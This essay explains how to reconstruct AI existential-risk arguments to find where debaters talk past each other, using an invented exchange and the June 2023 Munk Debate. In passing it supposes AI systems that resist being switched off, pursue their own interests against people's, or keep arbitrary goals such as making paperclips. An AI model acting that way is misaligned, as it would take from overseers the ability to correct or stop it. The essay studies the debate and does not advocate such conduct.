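# Reconstructing AI Risk Debates to Find Where the Participants Talk Past Each Other

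## What talking past each other means and how an argument is reconstructed

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who argue about whether advanced AI poses such a risk often finish with neither side persuaded and each convinced that the other ignored its main point. Some of their disagreements are about how machines or institutions will behave. In others, the two sides use the same word in different senses, or one side answers a claim the other never made.

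The analyst who tells these cases apart is a person or program that works out what each speaker argued in a recorded debate, an interview or a written exchange. The analyst's main tool is reconstruction, which means restating a speaker's argument as explicit premises leading to a conclusion. Much of the method comes from informal logic, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, developed in North America from the 1960s onward. Its founders wanted a logic for arguments as people make them in newspapers, courts and parliaments. More recently, computer scientists have tried to automate the analyst's work, under the name of argument mining.

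### One exchange and four diagnoses

In an invented exchange, Ana says, "Sooner or later somebody will build an AI more intelligent than we are, and we won't be able to control it. That could finish us." Ben answers, "Chess programs have been more intelligent than us since the 1990s, and nobody has lost control of one. And think of the diseases AI will cure." Ana says, "So you think every machine we build will be safe." Ben says, "I think that if one of them misbehaves, we'll switch it off."

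Ben's remark about diseases is a non-responsive reply, meaning it could be true without bearing on the claim it answers. To test for this, an analyst asks whether the original claim would be any more or less credible if the reply were true than if it were false. Ana's claim about control is equally credible whether or not AI cures diseases. The result depends on what Ana claimed, though. If she had concluded that governments should forbid such a machine, Ben's remark would be responsive, because forbidding it could mean giving up the cures. Analysts who interpret Ana's claim differently may therefore disagree about whether Ben answered it, which is why careful studies report inter-annotator agreement, or how often independent coders label the same text in the same way.

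When Ana says that Ben thinks every machine will be safe, she attributes to him a view he does not hold. This is a misattributed position, or straw man. An analyst can check for one by writing the attributed view as its own sentence and looking for a place where the other person asserts it or commits himself to it. Ben has said nothing that commits him to this view, and his next remark allows that some machines will misbehave. A straw man can work even when the person it misrepresents recognizes it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives one explanation, which is that people who use such fallacies may be trying to persuade an audience that does not know the details. Public debates on AI have such an audience.

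Two speakers really disagree only if there is a proposition, worded in a way both accept, that one affirms and the other denies. An analyst can check for such a proposition by trying to write it down. "If an AI tried to prevent people from switching it off, people would still succeed" is a fair candidate, because Ben seems to believe it, Ana seems not to, and neither has an obvious reason to object to the wording. "People will be able to control AI" is a much worse candidate because "control" is ambiguous. Ben may mean the power to shut a machine down while Ana means the power to steer what it does, in which case his yes and her no are compatible.

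In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. If the dispute arises only partly from that disagreement, it is partly verbal. He starts from a story of William James's in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the bystanders separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when two people accept the same sentence because each understands it differently.

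People are often bad at defining their own words, so Chalmers offers a test that does not require definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would resolve at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is substantive; otherwise it was probably verbal. For example, people arguing over whether the accused is a murderer can still disagree about who held the knife without using the word "murderer", while people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may struggle to say what they disagree about without the word "planet". In a variant of the test, the parties replace the contested word with two numbered terms, one for each definition, and check whether they disagree about anything that involves either term.

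Ana and Ben use "intelligent" in two senses. Intelligent-1 means better than people at some task, such as chess. Intelligent-2 means better than people at nearly every task, including planning, persuasion and writing software. Ben's point about chess programs concerns intelligence-1, and Ana can accept it without changing her own claim, which concerns intelligence-2. No chess program has intelligence-2, so that part of their disagreement was verbal. Their disagreement about the off switch remains, because both of them can state it without using the word "intelligent".

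Chalmers treats the test as a heuristic. It fails when the barred word is so basic that speakers have no other way to state the issue. In a language with a single moral term, for example, barring that term would prevent people from stating their moral disagreements without resolving them. A verdict also applies to a particular pair of speakers rather than to a topic, because one pair can disagree over a sentence because of usage and another because of facts. And some verbal disputes matter a good deal, as when a public decides whether to count an act as torture. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute really is merely verbal, the right thing to do would be to declare it over. An analyst who reaches that verdict too quickly therefore closes a question that is still open.

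### Rebuilding the two arguments

All four tests require the analyst to know what each speaker was claiming, which is rarely clear in ordinary talk. Informal logicians therefore begin by standardizing the text. They drop digressions, turn rhetorical questions into statements, clarify vague wording and add what the speaker left unsaid. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into small steps that a language model performs in order, and a person can follow nearly the same order by hand.

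The conclusion comes first, because the analyst can only recognise a premise by its support for something. Ana's conclusion is "That could finish us". Next come the premises she states, and then, for each of these, any reasons she gives for it. She states two premises and defends neither at length. Written out, with the contested word replaced, her argument so far reads:

- A1. Somebody will build an AI that outperforms people at nearly every task.
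- A2. People will not be able to control that AI.
- Conclusion. That AI might cause human extinction.

The conclusion does not follow yet. Nobody controls the tides either, and the tides have not finished us. Something has to connect the loss of control with extinction, and Ana did not say what. An implicit premise is one that the argument needs but the speaker did not state, and here the analyst has to supply it:

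- A3 (implicit). An AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, and that nobody controls, might act in ways that kill everyone.

Supplying unstated premises matters because a critic may reject them while accepting everything the speaker stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Humane Society co-ordinator who supported prison for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that minor penalties would not deter. The co-ordinator assumed that penalties ought to deter. Somebody who thinks that punishment should repay a wrong can accept the stated premise and remain unpersuaded. A reconstruction should not supply every assumption, since every argument rests on countless ones, and Pirozelli and colleagues warn that their system sometimes adds premises too trivial to state.

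Then the analyst draws the links between the claims. A2 and A3 are linked premises, which support the conclusion only in combination, so Ben needs to defeat only one of them. If Ana had also said that terrorists might use AI to design a virus, that would be an independent reason, and Ben would have to answer it too. Logicians call such reasons convergent. The links must not form a circle, because a premise that rests on the conclusion cannot support it.

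Ben is harder to reconstruct, because he never states a conclusion. The likeliest one is that an AI of the kind Ana fears will not cause human extinction, and the remark about the switch is his reason:

- B1. If an AI misbehaves, people will switch it off.
- B2 (implicit, supporting B1). People will notice the misbehaviour in time.
- B3 (implicit, supporting B1). The AI will not be able to stop them.

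The last step is to look for premises that conflict. A2 and B1 conflict if control includes the ability to switch a machine off. A divergence is an incompatible pair of premises like this, one from each speaker. This divergence depends on another, because Ben's confidence in the switch rests on B3, while Ana presumably thinks that a machine better than people at planning would anticipate the shutdown. The conflict over B3 is then the root, a divergence that does not depend on any other. Neither Ana nor Ben stated either of the two propositions that conflict there.

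### What charity changes

Of the readings a text allows, analysts following the principle of charity choose the one that makes the argument strongest or most coherent. To fill in an unstated premise, informal logicians often look for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a logical minimum, the weakest addition that connects the premises to the conclusion. A3 is an attempt at one. A hostile analyst could have written "Any AI that nobody controls will kill everyone". Ana's conclusion would still follow, but Ben could refute her by pointing to one uncontrolled computer worm that has killed no one. The analyst would then report that Ana and Ben disagree about whether uncontrolled software is always deadly, when they almost certainly do not. Ben may well grant that an uncontrolled AI could be deadly, which would explain why he cares about the switch.

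Ben's remark about diseases can be read just as charitably, as half of a practical argument that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger, so people should go on building it. On that reading he has said something Ana would probably contest, and he can no longer be accused of failing to respond to her. But this kind of charity has no natural stopping point. Depending on how charitable analysts are, they may find hardly any talking past in any debate or find it in every second sentence. The best argument near a speaker's words also may not be the speaker's own. An analyst who gives Ana a better premise than the one she had in mind is misreading her, as she misread Ben, though more kindly.

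A premise can also be too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this kind of complaint about the AI risk literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. According to the post, people defend the modest claim that such combinations are possible in theory, then overstate the chance of hostile AI as if they had defended something much stronger.

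Two analysts who both read Ana's argument charitably can fill the same gap with different premises. For the step from lost control to extinction, one might write that a capable AI could have any goals at all, including ones that leave no room for people. The other might write that rival armies will arm such machines, and that weapons nobody controls could kill everyone. Both premises are plausible, and neither is stronger than the conclusion requires. Ben could answer the premise about goals by arguing that such a clever machine would see that killing is wrong, but this would do little to rebut the premise about armies. Whether he is talking past Ana depends, in this case, on which analyst wrote her premise.

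Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument for existential risk from AI to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They look for a meaning of "intelligence" that makes each premise true. They think the premise about control is true if intelligence means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and the premise about goals is true if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They reject the argument as invalid because its central word changes meaning between premises. They argue that it also fails if the word keeps one meaning throughout. An AI with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, which removes the support for "any goals".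 Instrumental intelligence doesn't support the premise about control, since a Go program has plenty of it and isn't dangerous.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the same two premises as both referring to instrumental intelligence and concludes that the argument still stands. He could hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. To show how an AI might reflect on its goals, he imagines one that exists to make paperclips and asks itself whether preserving ecosystems might be a better aim. The standard it has for comparing the two is the number of paperclips, so it will keep its goal except in odd cases, such as when a stronger AI bribes it with paperclips. He concedes that the possibility of objective moral truths leaves some issues unsettled.

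Both readings are charitable. Müller and Cannon read each premise charitably on its own, while Häggström looked for a single sense of the word that would make the whole argument hold together. A principle of choosing the strongest or most coherent reading allows either. Häggström's reading is more likely to be what proponents of the argument mean, since he is one of them, but the text alone would not provide that evidence.

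Logic can't settle these disputes either, because "it doesn't follow" is always a provisional verdict on an argument in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Gerald Massey's point that finding one valid form that an argument fits is enough to show it is valid, but failing to find one proves little, since a better translation into logical form may turn up.

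### Argument maps

Lists of premises become unwieldy once a debate runs beyond a few lines, so analysts draw an argument map, a diagram of claims with links that show which support or attack which. John Henry Wigmore was charting the evidence in court cases this way in 1913. People now use software to make these maps. Argdown, for example, is a notation for writing them as text, and its manual page *Elements of an argument map* assigns green arrows to support, red to attack and purple to undercuts.

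An undercut attacks the inference from a premise to a conclusion without disputing either claim. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate it with the argument "The lawn is wet, therefore it rained". Someone who replies that the lawn is dry attacks the premise. Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but denies that this shows it rained, though it may have. The distinction goes back to the philosopher John Pollock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that he separated reasons for believing that a conclusion is false from reasons for doubting that the premises support it in the case at hand.

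Ben does both. "We'll switch it off" attacks Ana's claim that people will lose control. His remark about chess programs is better drawn as an undercut, because it only questions the step from "it surpasses us" to "we cannot control it" and gives no reason to think that people will control the AI Ana fears. An analyst who draws it as an attack on the claim itself will make a fair objection to an inference look like a poor argument for safety. Likewise, *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping the AI risk debate, draws Müller and Cannon's objection as an undercut, because they accept both premises, each in its own sense, but deny that the conclusion follows.

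The mapper must also decide when two sentences make the same claim, and comparing their wording is not enough. In Argdown's example, "He is the best football player in the world" makes one claim about Messi and another about Ronaldo. A mapper who puts Ana's "more intelligent than we are" and Ben's "more intelligent than us" in a single box misrepresents their verbal dispute as a contradiction. A finished map also does not show who is right. When a claim and its attackers are on an equal footing, the formal evaluation in *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* returns two consistent outcomes, one in which the claim stands and one in which the attackers do.

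### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a speaker's conclusion, so it depends on the person, whereas a divergence concerns premises. The term in this sense comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) brought it to a wider public on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Two people who disagree and want to make progress look for a double crux, which is a further statement they also disagree about and which would change one of their minds if they learned whether it was true. Suppose one person thinks that school pupils should wear uniforms and the other does not. Their double crux might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, if the supporter would abandon uniforms on learning that this is false and the opponent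 would accept them on learning that it is true. On CFAR's view, finding the double crux is already progress, because the two now agree about what would settle the matter, even if they cannot settle it today.

The procedure starts with definitions and a specific test case. Each person then lists their own cruxes alone, to avoid anchoring on the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate for a shared crux, each imagines it settled against their view and checks whether they would really change their mind. If the candidate is too abstract to investigate, they repeat the process on the more specific claims beneath it.

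Ana and Ben disagree about whether an AI could stop people from switching it off. This is a crux for Ana only if she would stop worrying once she learned that it could not. She might still worry, for example because she expects that nobody will want to switch off such a profitable machine. People can therefore disagree about a question that is a crux for neither of them. CFAR also allows for people with no single crux, such as someone with eight supporting beliefs of which any five would be enough. Where a crux does exist, it may change a person's view a little or a lot. Researchers can measure this with the value of information, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to reduce uncertainty about another.

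### What a transcript cannot supply

To apply Chalmers's test, one asks the parties whether they can say what they disagree about without using the disputed word. CFAR's technique relies on the idea that people know the structure of their own beliefs far better than an opponent does. People who reconstruct a published argument can sometimes get such help. After the paper appeared, one of its two authors posted the reconstruction on LessWrong as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, hoping readers would catch what the pair had missed.

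An analyst working from a recording cannot ask the speakers what they meant. After striking "intelligent" from Ana's side of the transcript, the analyst has to rephrase her claim, do the same for Ben's, and then judge whether the two rephrased sentences still conflict. The analyst also supplies everything marked implicit. Ben, for example, never said that people would notice the misbehaviour in time. He may firmly believe it, or he may never have thought about it. If asked, he might even give it up and defend his conclusion in some other way.

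## A single debate read by hand: the Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023 four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Within days, people who had watched the recording published accounts of who had failed to answer whom. Some of what they wrote can be checked, because the speakers had given interviews beforehand and one of them posted in the comments.

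According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker made a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Their final tally was 64 to 36, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists as a three-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion.

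A few days later Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote cannot show how many people switched. Suppose the same people voted both times and one in ten on each side switched. The 67 percent would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, leaving 63.6, which rounds to the published 64. Ten percent of the audience would have changed their minds, and neither side would have been more persuasive. Counting changes of mind requires matching each person's two answers, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did for 89 people at Harvard in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nobody knows how many people answered the Munk email, either.

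### Five ways of missing each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published his analysis on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum five days after the debate. He said he agreed with the motion. He also assumed that the speakers mostly meant what they said and were not just trying to win, which he admitted might be naive. He listed five ways the two sides talked past each other.

One source of confusion concerned the efforts people will make to keep AI safe. LeCun counted on those efforts and concluded that there was no existential risk. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would make those efforts. Byrnes compares this to two ways of thinking about fire. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through cities nowadays because fire codes and fire departments prevent it. A fire chief should still treat a spreading fire as a very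 serious problem, even though the two may have identical beliefs about fire. Byrnes thought this had added only a little confusion to the debate, and none in Mitchell's case, since she expected no existential risk in the foreseeable future to begin with.

Byrnes complained more about how the speakers handled time. The motion mentions no date and no type of AI. Yet all four speakers, and the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, argued about how soon machines might match people and whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would get there. As Byrnes heard them, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, in large part because language models were progressing. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research, such as his own. Mitchell thought that language models and LeCun's research were both dead ends,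 and that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future, a period she did not define. Byrnes answered that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

Whether this was drift depends on how one reads "poses". If the motion means that AI research will endanger humanity at some point, Mitchell's doubts about the next few decades don't count against it. If it means that there is a threat people have reason to act on now, her doubts are the right reply. Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the interviews. In hers, Mitchell says she could not possibly tell anyone what AI will be like in 500 years, so she probably was not denying that AI research will ever pose a threat. If "poses" is replaced with "will pose by 2050" and "will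 ever pose", as Chalmers's test suggests, she seems to dispute only the claim about 2050.

Byrnes also faulted his own side. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years, though he did not know whether Bengio believed this. Bengio does not seem to have believed it, since he told The Hub that he would be worried even if such AI were 20 years off, and that work on the problem should start whether the wait is three years or 30.

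The complaint about loaded associations is the hardest to check. Byrnes says that both sides made real arguments in a way that also conveyed a mood, which is a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find the truth. He quotes no instance, but Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, has likely examples. Mitchell compared restricting AI on speculation to halting vaccines on speculation, and Bengio brought up fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they were doing. Each comparison contains a claim, hers about the harm of acting on weak evidence and his about companies' incentives, but also associates the other side with something disreputable. An analyst can restate the claims without the comparisons, but close reading will not reveal how much the comparisons themselves influenced the audience.

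Byrnes objects that everyone on stage kept moving from the claim that AI is an existential risk to what governments should do about it. His own views show that these are separate questions, since he considered the risk very large but was weakly against a proposed ban on training very large models. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines must, and LeCun spent part of his opening statement arguing for open-source AI. *Munk debate on AI* (2025), a LessWrong post by a reader more sympathetic to LeCun, goes further and suggests that the debate was never really about the motion. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun called the risk "negligible". Taken literally, both statements can be true. The post suggests that a motion to slow down AI research, or to release the most advanced models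 as open source, would have suited the speakers better.

The literal reading makes the two sides look closer than they were. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Even if the asteroid figure is yearly, it comes to about one in a million over a century, which no change of wording can reconcile with 10 percent.

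### Whether ranking causes is a reply

The last item on Byrnes's list is a drift towards the question of which cause deserves attention. Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is doing already, such as spreading misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that by the same logic climate change is a distraction from obesity, and obesity from whatever else is in the news. He also says the near and distant problems overlap, because huge trained models are hard to inspect, which makes both recommendation algorithms and out-of-control AI harder to deal with. Finally, he says Mitchell is assuming that the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believes, the risk deserves attention even if that takes some away from other serious problems.

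A LessWrong reader objected that ranking causes is legitimate. If a government spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars, the reader argued, somebody ought to point out that the money had much better uses. Byrnes agreed that such trade-offs exist, since a person who gives a tenth of their income to climate work can't give the same money to heart disease. But he thought a serious ranking needs a probability, and that people should argue about whether it is closer to 10 percent or to one in a gazillion. He also doubted that Mitchell was trying to rank causes systematically.

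Mitchell's objection that talk of extinction crowds out talk of bias does not answer the motion, because it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. Ben's remark about curing diseases failed to answer Ana in the same way. The objection is a good one if the question is what to do, such as whether to pause AI research, and Tegmark had helped to lead a public call for a pause. Contrary to what Byrnes says, the argument does not strictly assume that the motion is false. Somebody who put the risk at one in 10,000 could consistently think that it gets too much attention. That person would need to compare the expected harms, though, because one in 10,000 of eight billion lives is 800,000, and Mitchell offered no such comparison.

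Even readers trying to be fair to Mitchell could get her wrong. One complained under von Wendt's post that people worried about extinction kept misunderstanding her, since her whole point was that AI is doing serious harm now. Another replied that the first reader had confused Melanie Mitchell with Meg Mitchell. The first reader then went back to the video behind the complaint and found that neither Mitchell was in it. The speakers were Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two researchers known for criticizing present-day AI.

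### Whether "we will solve it" concedes the risk

On stage, Bengio replied that LeCun had been proposing solutions, so LeCun must believe that "there is a problem that needs to be fixed", as quoted in *Munk debate on AI*. A commenter made much the same point to Byrnes. LeCun sometimes compares unsafe AI to a car designed without brakes, but if the car is so big that crashing it would destroy civilisation, that still sounds like an existential risk. Perhaps LeCun accepts the motion and only thinks the probability is lower.

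Byrnes replied that one could slightly reword what both sides said and get a very similar disagreement without the two sides talking past each other. In his parody, humanity would be extinct if every human jumped off a cliff at the same moment, but nobody calls this an existential risk because it is never going to happen, even without laws, activists or research to prevent it. Byrnes thinks LeCun sees AI in somewhat the same way.

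Byrnes did not write the rewording out, but it takes only two sentences:

- There is a serious chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone if its builders took no trouble over safety.
- There is a serious chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone even though its builders take the trouble they can be expected to take.

LeCun could accept the sentence about careless builders. He told The Hub that current language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if somebody scaled them up to human-level intelligence, though he did not believe scaling would get them there. He and Bengio really disagree about the sentence on builders who take the expected care, which Bengio would affirm and LeCun would reject.

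Bengio and LeCun could agree entirely about how dangerous a careless project would be and still be as far apart as they seemed on stage. Let q be the chance of extinction if nobody works on safety, and s the chance that the expected safety efforts remove the danger. The remaining risk is q × (1 − s). Suppose, with invented numbers, that both men put q at 0.5. If Bengio puts s at 0.8, his estimate of the remaining risk is 10 percent. If LeCun puts s at 0.999999, his estimate is one in two million. So Byrnes was right that the two sides were using different notions of risk, and that clearing this up would settle very little.

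### The proposed cruxes

Byrnes thought the biggest source of his disagreement with LeCun was LeCun's belief that he knows, at least in outline, how to build human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes had studied the proposal and concluded that it would produce AIs that pursue their own interests with no regard for ours. He expected several of LeCun's other arguments to depend on this belief. For example, LeCun says that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people with powerful AI. That does not work if nobody knows how to build AI that does what good people want.

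LeCun's interview with The Hub supports this reading up to a point. Asked which opposing argument he took most seriously, he named the question of how to design AI for safety, and added, "but I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He also said that nobody had built it yet and that he did not know whether it would work. But he gave other reasons for calm in the same interview. He said that if people cannot make AI safe they will not build it, just as they gave up nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which they had seriously considered in the 1950s. He also said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that orangutans have no such desire. If Byrnes persuaded LeCun that the design would fail, LeCun would still have these other reasons, so the design may not be a crux for him in CFAR's sense.

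When Byrnes discussed the post with readers, he wrote that LeCun considers the problem so easy that anybody looking at a future AI's source code could make it subservient with a moment's thought. Byrnes now thought it misleading to picture LeCun as having a clever plan. If so, the crux would be how difficult the problem is in general rather than the merits of one design, and a debate about it would go quite differently.

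For Mitchell, Byrnes proposed four propositions that he would try to persuade her of:

- Nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was a backwater, and researchers who doubt language models are already trying other approaches.
- Thirty years from now belongs to the foreseeable future. People plan that far ahead for the climate, for infrastructure and for their own retirement.
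- "Common sense" covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about right and wrong, and an AI could have the knowledge without the care. Some human sociopaths are like this.
- Something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a mathematical model, tested against data, that shows it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, we would worry without one.

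The proposition about common sense answers an argument from Mitchell's opening statement. She said it was a fallacy to imagine a machine that surpasses us in every respect yet lacks the common sense to see that we do not want it to fix the climate by killing us. She sees insight into one's own goals as part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon relied on a similar idea about general intelligence, and Häggström rejected it, so Byrnes would need to win that argument too before Mitchell had reason to change her mind.

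Byrnes's list also leaves out a reason she gave for her view. She told The Hub that the only plausible route to catastrophe was a malicious person using AI, and that she did not believe in that route, partly because an attacker would have to get through the layers of protection formed by society's institutions and technologies. So she could accept all four of Byrnes's propositions and still vote against the motion. Byrnes listed the beliefs of hers that he thinks are mistaken, as one would expect of an opponent, but her conclusion may not depend on them.

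### Von Wendt's table

Von Wendt wrote down all four speakers' answers to nine questions, as he understood them, and added a row for their favourite talking points. He did not look for failures of communication. The table below condenses his entries for five of the nine questions and puts Bengio and Tegmark in one column.

| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
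| Could malicious people cause an existential catastrophe with AI? | Yes | No, the good side will have better AI | No, AI will not make existing threats much worse |
| Could an AI cause one by going rogue? | Yes | No, nobody will build AI that isn't safe | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Would superhuman AI seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
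| What comes of taking the risk seriously? | People can prevent the worst | Caution stifles innovation | Attention moves away from the real risks |

Byrnes and von Wendt agree on the main point, that the side against the motion had no common position. LeCun expected very powerful AI and trusted its builders. Mitchell did not expect it for a long time, and several of her other answers follow from that. The more sympathetic *Munk debate on AI* draws the same distinction between them. The format made this awkward for Bengio and Tegmark, because arguing that engineers might fail answers LeCun but doesn't address Mitchell's case. Arguing that superhuman AI may be near answers only Mitchell, since LeCun doesn't deny it.

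Bengio corrected a mistake in the table. Von Wendt had recorded him as putting the probability of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Von Wendt, who was on Bengio's side of the debate, had mistaken an estimate that superhuman AI will exist for an estimate that it will be catastrophic. He changed the cell but left it in the row about existential risk, so the table has no figure from Bengio for the risk itself.

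Another cell in the table is doubtful, though nobody corrected it. Von Wendt included a row on the orthogonality thesis, although he notes that the speakers never used the term. He has Mitchell rejecting the thesis because a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what we really want. That reason does not contradict the thesis, because an AI could understand what we want and not care, as von Wendt himself tells a commenter. Either Mitchell made a poor argument against orthogonality, or she was arguing about something else and von Wendt translated it into his own side's terms. Her remarks about intelligence and insight into goals suggest that she might well reject the thesis if asked, but the table records an answer even though nobody had asked her.

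### Readers from the other side

Both of these analysts were partisans. Byrnes told a commenter that, if forced to pick a number, he would put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years above 50 percent. Von Wendt called himself heavily biased and counted himself among the 8 percent who were not prepared to change their minds, though he later explained that he only meant he knew the speakers' views too well to expect a surprise. His bias shows in his claim that Bengio and Tegmark argued from decades of research, while LeCun and Mitchell offered mere rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology and things turned out fine. A sceptical reader pointed out that Tegmark had also used a rule of thumb when he argued that weapons have grown steadily more destructive, from rocks to nuclear bombs. Von Wendt answered that, as he remembered it, Tegmark had not rested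 his conclusion on the trend. Still, both arguments are extrapolations from the past, and an analyst with no stake in the debate probably would not have put them in different categories.

MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary* is one example of how a reader from the other side might have coded the debate differently. In this episode of a machine learning podcast, Tim Scarfe and David Foster go through the debate and side with Mitchell. They say that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction, and that Bengio had no evidence that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They also found LeCun's statements too broad to support his position.

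Scarfe and Foster would not have listed the same confusions as Byrnes. They take the debate to be about how and when machines might surpass human intelligence, given what current systems can do, so they consider arguments about dates and language models on topic. They also want extraordinary evidence before anyone restricts AI research, which makes policy relevant too. Byrnes would try to talk Mitchell out of her demand for empirical evidence, whereas MLST treat it as the ordinary standard of science. This disagreement may be more basic than any of the five confusions, but Byrnes includes it only as the last of his four propositions for Mitchell.

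They also misread the other side. Overall, they concluded that no speaker had made a credible case that today's AI poses an existential threat, but Bengio was not arguing that it does. He had told The Hub that he did not consider current systems such as GPT-4 dangerous by themselves.

*Munk debate on AI* identifies another disagreement. Its author reads LeCun as advocating a different approach to AI safety, in which engineers build a system about as intelligent as a mouse, make it safe, and continue step by step to human level and beyond. This works only if there is no sudden jump along the way. In his interview, LeCun says it is science fiction to think that somebody will one day turn on a machine and find that it far exceeds human intelligence. Whether progress will be gradual is plausibly a crux for him, and both sides could accept that wording of the question. Neither Byrnes's list of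 cruxes for LeCun nor von Wendt's table includes it.

A commenter under von Wendt's post thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, including that AI will probably help with other existential risks. Von Wendt replied that this was irrelevant to whether AI itself poses such a risk. When someone asked Byrnes whether to weigh the catastrophes AI prevents against those it causes, he said he would estimate the two probabilities separately. The motion could refer to either a gross or a net threat. Byrnes and von Wendt read it as gross, which makes the point about other risks non-responsive. The commenter cares about the net effect on humanity's chances, so for them it is one of the most relevant points in the debate.

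These readers had no common set of categories, so one cannot calculate how often they agree. A rougher comparison of their verdicts shows a fairly clear pattern. They mostly agree about what LeCun and Mitchell believe, even when their sympathies differ, but they disagree about which remarks were beside the point. Each reader seems to have decided what the point was according to the side they were on.

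### An analyst who was one of the debaters

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, had the access that Byrnes and von Wendt lacked. In 2024 he debated the economist Robin Hanson for two hours, then published an analysis of the parts he considered most substantive, about 30 percent of the whole. Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to be catastrophic, says he debates to find the crux rather than to win.

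Shapira could therefore check his guesses with Hanson directly. Hanson expects that human-level AI may take a century, and when Shapira asked, he explained that he tracks the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. Shapira tracks how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well. Shapira also proposed a ranking in which evolution, human brains and future AI are fundamental forces, while culture only improves on one of them. Hanson rejected the ranking because he thinks culture is also a fundamental force. Both men are on record about this disagreement, and the analyses of the Munk Debate contain little that is comparable.

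But Shapira also had the last word. He spent five hours going over the recording, listening much more closely than he could during the debate, and came up with counterarguments he considered significantly better. The published analysis includes them alongside the replies he supposes Hanson would give.

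## Checking a restatement with the person who holds the position

Bengio looked at von Wendt's table and said that one of the numbers in it was not his. People usually know what they believe better than any reader of a transcript does, so an analyst can test a restatement by showing it to the person who supposedly holds the position and asking, "Is this what you think?" The answer, called the speaker's verdict, is the strongest evidence available on whether a position is misattributed, though analysts often have to do without it, and some choose to.

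### Three arguments without their owners

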